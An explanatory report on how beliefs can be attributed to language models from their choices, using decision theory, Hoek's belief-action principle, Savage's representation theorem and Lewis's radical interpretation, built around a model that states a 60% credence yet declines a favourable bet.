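# Attributing beliefs to AI systems from behaviour when belief is coarse-grained or fragmented

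## What it means to attribute a belief from behaviour

To believe something is to take it to be true. People attribute beliefs to one another constantly, mostly to make sense of what others do. In *Belief*, a survey article for cognitive scientists, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) give the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. Someone who sees her walk there can infer this belief and desire, and someone who already knows them can predict the walk. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also answer questions and make choices, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether the same reasoning works for them.

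*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) describes a case in which it is difficult to attribute a belief from behaviour. A language model puts the probability of an event at 60%, then turns down a bet on it at odds of two to one. Suppose the event is that a patient has chronic kidney disease, as in one group of the paper's prompts. Accepting the bet gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not, while declining gives zero points either way.

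An agent that cared only about points, and equally about each of them, would accept. Write *p* for the agent's credence that the patient has the disease, a credence being a degree of belief from 0 to 1. Weighting each result by how likely the agent takes it to be, accepting is worth

2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points,

and declining is worth nothing. Accepting comes out ahead whenever *p* is above one third. At a credence of 0.6 the bet is worth 0.8 points, so the case is not a close one. For a bet that wins *r* points and loses one, the same sum gives a threshold of 1/(*r* + 1), which falls to 5% when the prize is nineteen points.

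A language model consists of a very large set of numerical weights. Developers set these by training the model to predict words in a mass of human writing, and often train it further on people's ratings of its answers. When a user supplies a prompt, software samples a response from the probabilities the model assigns to possible continuations, as Lederman and Mahowald outline in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). The same prompt can therefore produce different responses. The text a model is working from at a given moment fills its context window, and Smolin and Wilder use "instance" for a model together with that text. If one conversation contains the request for a probability and a fresh conversation contains the bet, two instances of one model have answered, and each has had to assess the patient from scratch. In a separate essay, Wilder leaves open whether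 the thing that believes is the bare model, the model plus its operator's standing instructions, or the model plus a whole conversation.

### Four readings of the refusal

The model may have no belief about the patient. It may have produced "60%" because text of that sort tends to follow such a question, and refused for an unrelated reason. Wilder describes the extreme case, an agent so disordered that its response to one situation doesn't help predict its response to another. A single clash between answers is weak evidence of disorder on that scale, since people also say one thing and bet another, and hardly anyone concludes that they believe nothing.

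Alternatively, the model may have a belief that its stated probability doesn't accurately reflect. If its credence were really 0.25, the bet would have an expected value of minus a quarter of a point, and the model would be right to refuse it. Smolin and Wilder allow for this by treating a stated probability as one of several measurements of a latent belief, which is a degree of belief that an observer infers statistically from many responses rather than from any single one.

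A third possibility is that the credence is 0.6 but the model does not value points as the calculation assumed. Refusing makes sense at that credence if losing a point matters more than three times as much as winning one. It also makes sense if the model would give up more than 0.8 points to avoid betting at all, which might be reasonable when the bet is about somebody's kidneys. The prompt also asks whether the model would *recommend* accepting, so the points may belong to somebody else, and the model may be giving cautious advice to a stranger. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could rationalise different behaviour in betting contexts, and they take no stance on whether such behaviour is irrational.

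The remaining interpretation is that the model uses the patient's age and medical history when asked for a probability, but not when offered a bet. Its response to the bet would depend on something else, perhaps a general association between gambling and bad advice. The model would then have the information for the purpose of answering questions but not for choosing bets.

A single refusal is consistent with all of these readings, but further choices can begin to separate them. Suppose the experimenter drops the bet and tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least one third. A model that has a credence of 0.6 and is averse to gambling should now recommend screening, while a model with a credence of 0.25 should not. The fourth reading makes no prediction until someone specifies which tasks the model can use the information for. Smolin and Wilder ran comparisons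 of this kind on nine models and found that conflicts between answers under different framings largely disappear in the strongest.

### Worlds, credences and utilities

A probability such as 60% has to be assigned to something, and philosophers often use possible worlds to define what that is. A possible world is a complete way things could be. Schwarz, in *Possible worlds and non-principal ultrafilters*, compares a world to an extremely specific story that leaves no question open. In one such story, the patient has kidney disease, it is raining in Lisbon and there are seven coins in the patient's pocket. Another is identical except that there are eight coins. On the view used here, a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, so the proposition that it is raining in Lisbon is the set of all worlds where that is so. One proposition entails another when every world in the first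 set is also in the second. For example, "it is pouring" entails "it is raining" because it is raining in every world where it is pouring.

An agent's credences measure how likely it takes each of these sets to be. In the standard theory they obey the rules of probability, so a credence of 0.6 that the patient is ill goes with a credence of 0.4 that the patient is not. Utilities measure how much the agent values each outcome. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* combines credences and utilities in the example of someone who finds a mushroom and is fairly sure it is a delicious paddy straw, though it might be a deadly death cap.

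| | Paddy straw (credence 0.8) | Death cap (credence 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat it | +1 | −100 | −19.2 |
| Leave it | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An option's expected utility is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will result. For eating, that is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Going hungry is unpleasant but has a much higher expected utility. According to the textbook's central principle, a rational agent picks an option with the highest expected utility.

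With these utilities, eating the mushroom is better only if the credence that it is safe exceeds 99/101, or about 98%. Someone who is 95% sure will leave it alone, and nobody would infer that they think it is poisonous. So it is not generally odd to decline to act on something one thinks is likely. The kidney bet looks odd because its stakes, counted in points, set the threshold at only one third.

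Both examples are decision problems. *Questions in Action* (Hoek 2022) defines an option as a function that assigns a utility to every possible world, and a decision problem as a finite set of options. If utilities equal points, "accept" assigns 2 to each world in which the patient has the disease and −1 to every other world, while "decline" assigns 0 to every world.

None of this yet explains what it is to *have* a credence of 0.6. The textbook presents this as a serious puzzle. If a person is a large swarm of particles, what about the swarm makes it true that it believes in extraterrestrial life, and believes it to a particular degree? One answer comes from decision theory. Very roughly, to have certain credences and utilities is to act in a way that would make sense given them. This answer requires a belief-action principle, a rule that specifies which dispositions to act go with a given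 belief.

Rules that tie a single belief to a single kind of conduct face an old objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) traces at least to Roderick Chisholm in 1957. A person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also believe that it will keep the water off and would rather stay dry. Someone who enjoys getting wet can have the same belief and leave the umbrella at home. Decision theorists answer the objection by attributing credences and utilities together. But then any surprising choice, including a refused bet, can count against the assumed utilities as much as against the assumed belief.

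### Two senses of "coarse-grained"

A coarse-grained theory of belief treats propositions as sets of possible worlds, so sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same belief content, however differently people react to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the example of a job application with a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of failure. The two descriptions are true in the same worlds, yet people are more willing to believe in a good outcome when they hear the first. On a fine-grained theory, the descriptions can differ in content, and a person can believe one without believing the other.

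Ordinary judgement favours the fine-grained view. "All woodchucks are woodchucks" is trivial, but a zoologist might have to tell you that all woodchucks are whistle-pigs, even though both sentences are true in every possible world. Mathematics is a harder case for the coarse-grained view, since "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's last theorem are also both true in every world. In the standard models, a person believes whatever holds in all the worlds their beliefs leave open. This makes everyone logically omniscient, meaning that they believe every logical truth and everything that follows from their beliefs.

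*Attitudes, the Pragmatic Theory*, a lecture handout (Yablo 2011), gives a reason to accept a theory with that result, based on where beliefs get their content. If a belief is about whatever outside condition it varies with, then two conditions that hold in exactly the same worlds cannot give rise to two contents, because anything that varies with one varies with the other. The definition of an option in terms of worlds and utilities supports the same conclusion. A bet that pays if the Pope arrives within a fortnight pays in the same worlds as a bet that pays if he arrives within a couple of weeks, so the two bets are the same option. A theory that predicts choices from worlds and utilities alone therefore cannot predict that someone will take one bet and refuse the other.

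Yablo lists the main responses to the problem. Frege's followers make contents finer-grained than sets of worlds. Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames hold that anyone who believes one sentence also believes the other, despite appearances. Mark Crimmins and John Perry add a third element to the believer and the content, the particular state through which the believer holds that content. Robert Stalnaker, the best-known defender of coarse-grained content, denies that the two sentences are equivalent in the context of a belief report. On his approach, a person who doubts that woodchucks are whistle-pigs is unsure whether they are in a world where "whistle-pig" names the woodchuck or one where it names some other animal.

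Finer-grained contents would not help much to explain the kidney case. The request for a probability and the offer of the bet describe the event in the same words, that this patient has chronic kidney disease, so a fine-grained theorist cannot explain the clash by a difference in wording.

In this report, "coarse-grained" always describes the content of a belief. Sturgeon uses the term to describe the attitude instead. He calls belief coarse-grained when people treat it as believing, disbelieving or suspending judgement, and fine-grained when they speak of levels of confidence. A theorist can work with precise credences and still hold that they attach to sets of possible worlds, and this combination matters for the kidney bet.

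### Fragmented belief

In a story by Hoek, Juliet comes home to a note that someone has called. The first part of the number is smudged, but she sees that it ends in 6300, recognises it as Romeo's and sets off to see him. He is out. In a phone booth she starts to dial his number but cannot remember the last four digits, although she acted on that same information at home. It is hard to describe her with one set of credences for all occasions, because whether we say that she has the information or that she lacks it, we get one of her two actions wrong. Some philosophers say that her belief is fragmented, meaning that information guides some of her choices and not others, so that no single coherent picture governs them all. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, in *Fragmentation and Information Access*, hold that finite agents cannot avoid this condition, and they represent a mind by an access table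 that pairs purposes with the information available for each. For the model that refused the bet, such a table might list a credence of 0.6 for reporting probabilities and a credence below one third for betting.

### Patterns of behaviour or inner states

Philosophers also disagree about what would make any such attribution true. According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict or explain its behaviour as rational. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are its best-known defenders, and Dennett accepts that on his version a sufficiently sophisticated chess program would have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald stress that the view does not require consciousness, intelligence or a particular internal counterpart for each belief. According to representationalism, belief requires an internal state that carries the content and plays the right causal role, for instance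 by being available for reasoning and for working out how to get what one wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Rudolfo, an alien who lands on Earth, becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, and behaves exactly like a normal human being. An interpretationist can credit Rudolfo with beliefs about tax deadlines without knowing what is inside his head, but a representationalist cannot do so until someone has checked that he has the right internal states.

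For the kidney bet, an interpretationist would examine many more of the model's choices and ask whether some sensible assignment of credences and utilities fits them. The assignment must be sensible because, as Wilder points out, sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. A representationalist would instead ask whether a state inside the model carries the information that the patient is probably ill, and whether that state influences the answer about the bet.

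## How a coarse-grained theory of belief predicts action

To check an attributed belief against behaviour, an observer needs a rule for predicting from it what the believer will do. The rule philosophers most often use goes back to the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey.

### Belief and desire as paired dispositions

Ramsey's simplest example of a believer is a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar because eating one had unpleasant results. In "Facts and Propositions" (1927), he treated this avoidance as a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), he told beliefs apart by their causes and effects. If the same things lead a person to accept two sentences, and accepting either one leads to the same conduct, the sentences express one belief even if their wording differs. He thought human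 belief was more complicated because it involves words, spoken or imagined, and an attitude of assertion towards them. But he did not think that private feelings could measure how firmly anyone believes something, and he reported that he could not recognise in himself any feeling that varied with the strength of his beliefs.

The chicken's behaviour also gives some clue to what its belief is about. Avoiding the caterpillar benefits the chicken if the caterpillar is poisonous; otherwise the chicken misses a meal. This illustrates what the history of mathematics website MacTutor calls "Ramsey's principle", the idea that the content of a true belief depends on the kind of success that holding it ensures.

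Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire together in *Inquiry* (1984), in passages that Stanley quotes in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*. To want something is to be inclined towards acts that would help bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be inclined towards acts that would help satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Sydney's walk to the fridge would get her a beer in a world where there is beer in the fridge, but not in a world where all the beer is in the cellar. So if she wants a beer, the walk is a sign that she thinks there is one in the fridge. Because each state is defined in terms of the other, an observer has some room to explain the same act by a different belief paired with a different desire.

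Stalnaker adds a causal condition. Under optimal conditions, a person believes that it is raining only if it is raining, and because it is raining. He calls this relation indication. A tree's rings indicate its age in the same sense, but the tree has no belief about its age, because the rings do not combine with desires to guide anything it does.

Stalnaker thinks both parts of the account favour coarse-grained content. Yablo sets out the argument from the causal part, which is that a state that indicates one condition also indicates any other condition that holds in exactly the same worlds. Stanley observes that this presumably assumes that facts themselves are coarse-grained. The part about action supplies a separate argument. Someone choosing wine for a dinner party has to distinguish possibilities in which the host serves beef from those in which the host serves chicken. They might do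 this with an English sentence, a mental image of a steak or something quite unlike either, and Stalnaker holds that the medium is not essential to deliberation or to explaining what they do. Two agents could therefore have the same beliefs in radically different forms. An observer could attribute those beliefs without first settling how the agent's brain encodes them, which Stanley describes as a thorny empirical question.

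This second argument is weaker if the form of a belief affects what the believer can do with it, as seems to happen when Juliet recognises the end of Romeo's number but cannot recall it. Stalnaker wrote that he had an argument for his way of individuating contents but also examples that seemed to tell against it, so the proper response was "not so clear".

Attributing beliefs one at a time is awkward because what people do depends on many beliefs at once. Pettit (1998), in *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory*, describes how Stalnaker avoids this by starting with the whole belief state. Its content is the set of worlds in which the agent's behaviour would best satisfy their desires, and the agent believes whatever is true in all of those worlds. Ramsey's later description of belief as a "map by which we steer" fits this picture, since a single map serves for every journey. Pettit thinks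 the account needs qualifying to fit real people. An observer should probably ignore behaviour that results from inattention, bad logic or weakness of will, and may have to allow that people switch between sets of worlds, though each allowance makes a failed prediction easier to excuse.

### Acting on a belief

The traditional rule, which Hoek calls the classical belief-action principle, is that a belief that *p* appears in behaviour as a general disposition to act on *p*. Hoek finds versions of it in Dennett and Stalnaker, and also in Jerry Fodor, a leading representationalist, so philosophers can agree on how belief leads to action while disagreeing about what a belief is.

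Hoek defines "acting on *p*" in terms of options and decision problems. Option *a* *p*-dominates option *b* if *a* has a higher utility than *b* in every world where *p* is true. The formal version of the principle links a belief that *p* to a disposition to forgo *p*-dominated options in all decision situations.

Hoek borrows a decision problem from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A guest is choosing a wine to bring to dinner and wants it to suit the food, but does not know what the food will be.

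| | Chicken | Beef | Herring |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Red | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Rosé | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

If the guest believes that dinner is beef, red dominates the other two wines, so the principle predicts red. If the guest believes only that dinner is not beef, white dominates because it has the highest utility for both chicken and herring. If the guest has only ruled out herring, no wine is better than another for both chicken and beef, so the principle doesn't predict which of the three the guest will bring.

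Observers can also use the principle to rule beliefs out. In Hoek's example, an observer who sees someone calmly sipping a cup of tea can reasonably infer that the drinker does not believe the tea is poisoned. This inference would be unreliable if people commonly failed to act on what they believed.

### Adding degrees of belief

Most guests are not certain about the menu. Suppose this one has a credence of 0.2 in chicken, 0.7 in beef and 0.1 in herring. The expected utilities are:

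- white: 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.4
- red: 0.2 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.6
- rosé: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0

The guest brings red. An observer who sees the bottle, and knows the utilities but not the credences, can run the calculation backwards. Write *b* for the guest's credence in beef and *h* for the credence in herring, so that the credence in chicken is 1 − *b* − *h*. Red is then worth *b* − *h* and white is worth 1 − 2*b*. Red comes out ahead of white when

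*b* − *h* > 1 − 2*b*, which means *b* > 1/3 + *h*/3.

Any guest who meets this condition also prefers red to rosé. So, leaving ties aside, choosing red shows that the guest's credence in beef exceeds one third plus a third of their credence in herring. This threshold is one third if they have ruled out herring and 0.4 if their credence in herring is 0.2. An observer can therefore infer a range for the guest's credence from the choice of bottle, but not an exact value.

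A guest who brings rosé is harder to explain. Rosé's expected utility is half the credence in chicken minus the credence in herring, so it can't exceed the average for red and white, which is half the credence in chicken. Rosé therefore can't beat both of the other wines, whatever the guest's credences. It can tie with both only when the guest has ruled out herring and thinks chicken exactly twice as likely as beef. So with the utilities fixed, the theory does more than redescribe whatever the guest does. An observer could still rescue the theory by deciding that this guest likes rosé.

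The rule about dominance follows from expected utility if the agent is certain of *p*, because then only the worlds where *p* is true affect the sum. Short of certainty, the stakes matter. Suppose that one option beats another by at least *m* when *p* is true and loses to it by at most *M* when *p* is false. The first option is sure to have the higher expected utility once the agent's credence in *p* exceeds

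*M* / (*m* + *M*).

This formula also gives the earlier thresholds of one third for the kidney bet and about 98% for the mushroom. Someone who is 95% sure that the mushroom is safe will therefore rightly choose an option that is dominated if the mushroom is safe. If "believes" means anything less than "is certain", the classical principle fails in such cases. So a test needs to specify the stakes as well as the belief.

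A test also needs to specify the agent's options correctly. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, points out that an agent's credences and utilities do not yield a prediction until someone specifies what the agent is choosing between. In one example, a person finds blueberries that, for all they know, might be poisonous tutsan berries. If a theorist lists "eat a blueberry" as an option, the calculation ignores the risk of poisoning, and eating can look like the best choice even for somebody who is fairly sure that the berries are tutsan. An option should therefore not include information that the agent lacks. By the same reasoning, "bring whichever wine suits the food" is not among the guest's options, although it would score 1 in every column. Schwarz also suggests that the list should cover everything the agent can do and include nothing the agent can't do. An experimenter who offers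 a language model two answers has probably not covered everything it can do, since the model can also produce a refusal, a question or a compromise.

### Acting on what a belief entails

The classical principle has a consequence that its supporters may not have wanted. Suppose that *p* entails *q*, and let *b* be any option that is dominated given *q*. Then:

1. Some alternative *a* has a higher utility than *b* in every world where *q* is true.
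2. Because *p* entails *q*, every world where *p* is true is one of those worlds.
3. So *a* has a higher utility than *b* in every world where *p* is true, and *b* is dominated given *p*.

An agent disposed to forgo everything that is dominated given *p* will therefore forgo everything dominated given *q*, which means that whoever acts on *p* also acts on *q*. A guest who believes that dinner is chicken will avoid red and rosé, just as a guest who believed only that dinner is not beef would. The same goes for any other choice in which it matters whether dinner is beef.

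To get from conduct to belief, Hoek adds what he calls the Duck Principle. If an agent has the dispositions that go with a certain belief, and has them because of their beliefs, then the agent has that belief. Together with the classical principle, this implies that people believe everything that any one of their beliefs entails. Because the Duck Principle applies only where beliefs produce the dispositions, it excludes a guest who avoids red only out of old habit. For the same reason, it can help an observer decide what a language model believes if it has beliefs, but not whether it has any. Pettit defends a requirement in the opposite direction. However readily someone asserts a thing, we would hesitate to say that they believe it if they were not disposed to act as if it were true.

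Another argument reaches much the same conclusion without mentioning action. Speaks (2007), in *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions*, starts from the view that propositions are sets of worlds. If *p* entails *q*, then "*p*" and "*p* and *q*" are true in the same worlds and so express the same proposition. Anyone who believes *p* therefore believes *p* and *q*, and if believing a conjunction involves believing each part of it, they believe *q*. A critic can block this argument by rejecting coarse-grained content, but that does not affect the argument from dominance.

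Necessary truths are an extreme case. Because they are true in every world, an agent need only avoid options that are worse in every world to act on one. On the coarse-grained view, a pupil who writes that 17 × 23 is 381 has chosen such an option, because 391 would have earned the mark in every world. Pettit accepts that, on this approach, a person who assents to a necessary falsehood does not really believe it, but only believes that the words express a truth.

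### Combining beliefs

Beliefs often guide choices jointly. Suppose a guest believes that dinner is not chicken and also believes that it is not herring. Together, these beliefs mean that the guest should choose red. But neither belief alone makes any of the three wines dominated, so the principle, applied to each belief separately, does not forbid white. Hoek solves this problem by extending the principle to composite decisions, which are made up of several choices. He supports the extension with a Dutch book argument, in which an agent faces a series of choices that together leave them worse off than they needed to be.

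Suppose the guest picks white. Someone then offers a bet that wins 1 if dinner is not chicken and loses 2 if it is. A guest who acts on the belief that it is not chicken has to accept. Adding the bet to the wine gives these totals, shown beside those for a guest who brings red and declines:

| | Chicken | Beef | Herring |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, and accept the bet | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Red, and decline the bet | 0 | 1 | −1 |

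The second row is better for chicken and for beef, the only dishes left for someone who believes that it is not herring, so white with the bet is dominated given that belief. If the guest picks white, declining the bet goes against one of their beliefs and accepting it goes against the other. The guest can act on both beliefs only by avoiding white. Hoek proves the general result by choosing a prize small enough, and a penalty large enough, to produce this pattern for any two beliefs. It follows that agents who satisfy the classical principle act on the conjunction of their beliefs. They also cannot have inconsistent beliefs, because no world makes all of an inconsistent set true, so every option would count as dominated and the agent could not avoid them all.

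The proof depends on treating the two choices as parts of one decision. If one instance of a language model picks the wine and another instance, in a fresh conversation, considers the bet, neither has been given the composite choice. The result also does not hold for beliefs that fall short of certainty. With the credences used earlier, the guest is 80% sure that dinner is not chicken and 90% sure that it is not herring, but only 70% sure that it is neither. Inference from a single premise is safer, since a proposition cannot be less probable than something that entails it.

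### Why finer contents leave the predictions unchanged

Hoek argues that one obvious response, giving beliefs finer contents, would not change what the theory predicts. With finer contents, a traveller can believe that they need pills for 14 days without believing that they need pills for a fortnight. But under the classical principle, which options the traveller will forgo depends only on the worlds in which the belief is true, and these are the same for both beliefs. The theory therefore predicts that the traveller will pack the same number of pills with either belief.

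The same is true of a theorist who keeps coarse contents but denies that people believe everything their beliefs entail. Such a theorist can say that a mathematician acquires a new belief by proving a theorem, but cannot explain how the proof enables the mathematician to do anything new, because the original beliefs already came with all the relevant dispositions. Predicting different behaviour requires changing the link between belief and action. Hoek does this by tying each belief to the choices that raise the question it answers.

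### Three predictions for a test

Experimenters who know an agent's utilities and options can test the classical view on at least three points.

On a coarse-grained theory of belief, redescribing the options should not change what someone chooses. A guest deciding which bottle to bring faces the same decision problem whether the menu says "beef" or "meat from cattle", as with the two bets on the Pope's arrival, and should bring the same bottle. Bringing a different one would count against the theory only if the guest understood both descriptions. Someone who has never met the phrase "meat from cattle", like the person unsure what "whistle-pig" names, could treat the two menus differently without failing to act on their beliefs.

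An agent should also act on the consequences of its beliefs. Beef is red meat, so a guest who would bet on beef should accept a bet on red meat with the same prize and the same penalty. This holds however confident the guest is, so the experimenter does not need to know the guest's credence. People often fail such tests when the entailment is less obvious.

Finally, a single belief should guide different tasks. A guest who brings red has a credence in beef of at least one third, and a bet on beef that wins two points or loses one is worth accepting at any credence above one third. So if points measure utility in both tasks, a guest who prefers red should also accept the bet. If the guest brings red but refuses the bet, no single credence in beef explains both choices, unless it is exactly one third. The observer then has to revise the utilities or the options, or give up the assumption that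 one belief state produced both choices. Because a language model's answers vary from sample to sample, the experimenter has to repeat each task and compare how often the model chooses red with how often it accepts the bet.

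## What choices leave undetermined about belief

If a guest brings red wine and then refuses to bet that beef will be served, the observer was wrong about something, but the refusal does not show whether the error concerned the guest's credence, utilities, options or rationality. A successful prediction can also mislead, because an error about the guest's beliefs may cancel out an error about their desires. Unlimited data about choices would not remove this difficulty.

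### Trading credence against value

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and values money equally whether or not it rains. A bet pays *r* pounds if it rains and costs one pound if it stays dry. If pounds measure utility, the bet is worth 0.6*r* − 0.4, so they accept it whenever *r* is above two thirds.

A street performer has a credence of only 0.3 in rain, but she earns nothing on wet days and values any outcome in rain 3.5 times as much as the same outcome in dry weather. For her the bet is worth 0.3 × 3.5 × *r* − 0.7, or 1.05*r* − 0.7, so she too accepts whenever *r* is above two thirds. The two people will make the same choices whatever the prize, and will also agree about any other options whose results depend on rain. An option that yields *x* in rain and *y* in dry weather has an expected utility of 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* for the first person and 1.05*x* + 0.7*y*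 for the performer. Because 0.6/0.4 equals (0.3 × 3.5)/0.7, the second figure is always 1.75 times the first, and both people rank all options in the same order.

The same works for other numbers. Someone with a credence of *q* in rain will choose exactly like someone with a credence of *p* and equal stakes if they value outcomes in rain

[*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *q*)/*q*]

times as much as outcomes in dry weather. Any *q* strictly between 0 and 1 will do. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general formula for any finite number of states.

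Leonard Savage's representation theorem, published in 1954, is the best-known attempt to derive a unique credence from choices. Savage shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, the agent chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single probability function. The street performer meets two of these conditions that look as if they should exclude her. The first is that someone who prefers one prize to another must still prefer it whatever event occurs, unless they treat the event as impossible. The performer meets this condition because she prefers more money to less in any weather. The second is that someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on a football result must do so whatever the prize is. She meets this one because the factor of 3.5 applies to every prize.

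Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose preferences have the same structure. His wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her, and he gives each result a credence of one half. If she died, any sum of money would be worth half as much to him. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's conditions, yet Savage's method would assign him a credence of two thirds in her survival. To rule out such cases, Savage must also assume that a prize is worth the same to the agent in every state of the world. When the economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter, Savage called it serious but said he was willing to live with it "until something better comes along."

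Tsakas offers a partial way out. In his example, a woman's paralysed husband may or may not recover, and she would value money more if he did. He is also in a drug trial, and she knows that he had an even chance of receiving the drug. An experimenter can offer her bets on whether he received it that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he does not. Her credence in recovery has no effect on how she ranks the bets within either group. Suppose they show a credence of 0.75 that he received the drug if he recovers, and 0.375 if he doesn't. Her credence *R* in his recovery must then satisfy

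0.75*R* + 0.375(1 − *R*) = 0.5,

which makes it one third. The method still assumes something about her desires, namely that once his health is settled she doesn't care which treatment he had. That is much easier to believe than that she doesn't care about his health.

### The bubble puzzle

Williams (2016) argues in *Representational Scepticism* that choices can also leave open what an agent's beliefs are about. Karl sees banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw, and hits the near end to send them into the air where he can catch them. He would do this if he thought he lived in a world like ours and wanted to be rich in it, which is the obvious explanation. But he would also do it if he thought the world was normal only in a "bubble" a few hundred miles across, with a void outside, and wanted to be rich in a world like that.

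To extend this to everything Karl might do, Williams sorts possible worlds into cells. Two worlds belong to the same cell if they match in everything Karl could observe or do. Suppose a cell contains an ordinary world with a credence of 0.09 and a utility of 10, and its bubble twin with a credence of 0.01 and a utility of 0. The cell has a total probability of 0.1 and an average utility of 9. If the two worlds swap both their credences and their utilities, these two figures stay the same, and on one standard version of decision theory Karl's choices depend only on such figures. New evidence never separates the worlds within a cell, so his later choices stay the same too. After such a swap in every cell, Karl firmly believes in the bubble but behaves exactly as before.

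The argument is less straightforward in causal decision theory, where an agent separately weighs the background conditions that their acts can't affect. Swapping worlds in pairs can then change an act's expected utility. Williams restores the result by swapping credences and utilities between whole background hypotheses.

Both explanations of Karl's behaviour give the same predictions, so an experimenter who only wants to predict him can ignore the puzzle. Interpretationists have to address it, because they hold that Karl's beliefs just are the ones that best rationalise his behaviour. If rationalising behaviour is the only test, there is no fact about whether Karl ever thinks about distant stars. Williams concludes that most interpretationists will have to look for further constraints.

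### Agents of unknown rationality

Karl and the street performer choose sensibly, given their beliefs and desires. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's intelligence, biases and mistakes. They also suppose that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation would provide no new information.

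Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the rewards are. For example, a commuter who takes an umbrella when the sky is grey and leaves it at home when it is clear may want to stay dry and be good at it. She may also want to get wet and always pick the worst means to that end, or she may want nothing and follow a fixed routine.

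Scientists normally deal with this kind of freedom by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference does not help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. The fixed routine is among the shortest explanations, since it needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account of somebody's goals and biases is longer, and there is always another account of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans against their own goals. These comparisons depend on the programming language, and a contrived language could make any explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined satisfactorily.

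They write about preferences, but the difficulty extends to beliefs, because a planner can incorporate an agent's false beliefs. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what the agent wants or how it reasons, which no amount of behaviour can supply. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

### Constraints on interpretation

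Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks how the physical facts about a person, Karl, could settle what he believes, desires and means. Two of Lewis's six principles matter most here. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, which excludes the commuter who perversely fails to get wet. Under the Principle of Charity, Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, by our standards. He can still disagree with us, but a common way of learning from evidence should lead roughly to our beliefs from our evidence and to his beliefs from his. Common basic values should likewise lead to our different desires, given our different beliefs. Lewis also allows for the effects of upbringing, such as whether someone has learned to like raw eel.

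These principles favour the ordinary interpretations. If the street performer has seen a reliable forecast of a 60% chance of rain, a credence of 0.3 fits her evidence badly. Her unusual valuation of money is reasonable for someone who loses her income on wet days, but would be odd in an office worker. Karl has seen nothing to suggest that the universe stops a few hundred miles away. Lewis was so confident in this approach that if anyone proved that two interpretations could fit every known constraint perfectly, he would conclude that a constraint was missing, but this doesn't help an observer find it. Williams's theory in *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* (2021) also requires a distinct inner state that plays the role of a belief.

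For language models, Wilder proposes a standard close to Lewis's, in which an observer compares the model with the beliefs a rational agent ought to form in the circumstances. Wilder thinks predictable behaviour is not enough, since a system can be perfectly predictable without believing anything. Smolin and Wilder also require simplicity. They allow one number for each case, and the model must become more likely to choose an act as that number rises. They note that without a restriction like this, a single number could encode any behaviour. Their rule avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's objection only because it is limited to explanations that look like beliefs, and this limit is itself a normative assumption.

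### What the constraints assume about a machine

Charity requires an observer to decide what evidence the machine has. For a language model, this might be its training text, the prompt or both. A prompt that describes a patient may be evidence about a patient, or only evidence that somebody wrote a description. The bubble puzzle is more pressing for a chatbot that only reads and writes text than for Karl, because the chatbot has such narrow contact with the world. A world with a real patient and a world in which a researcher invented the case could match in every word the chatbot will ever read or write. The two worlds would then share a cell, and the chatbot's choices could not show which one it believed it was in.

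An observer also has to decide what counts as normal for the machine. In a postscript, Lewis (1983) revised his view so that an interpretation has to fit Karl's kind as a whole, even if it fits Karl himself badly. He compares a faulty pocket calculator, whose internal states still represent the same numbers as they do in working calculators of that model. By the same reasoning, if most instances of an AI system accept the kidney bet, one that refuses might count as malfunctioning. But the relevant kind could be all instances of one language model or all language models, and Lewis admits that where the choice of kind matters, the attitudes may be indeterminate.

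Shared values are perhaps the least safe assumption. A model trained on people's ratings may tend to give whichever answer raters would approve of, and its refusal would then reflect what it expects them to approve of. An experimenter who treats the kidney bet's payoffs of two points and one point as utilities assumes that the model has adopted the prompt's scoring as its goal. Changing the stated payoffs partly tests this, since a model that ignores them is not maximising points. But the street performer also responds to the size of the prize, and an observer who treated the pounds as her utilities would still get her credence wrong.

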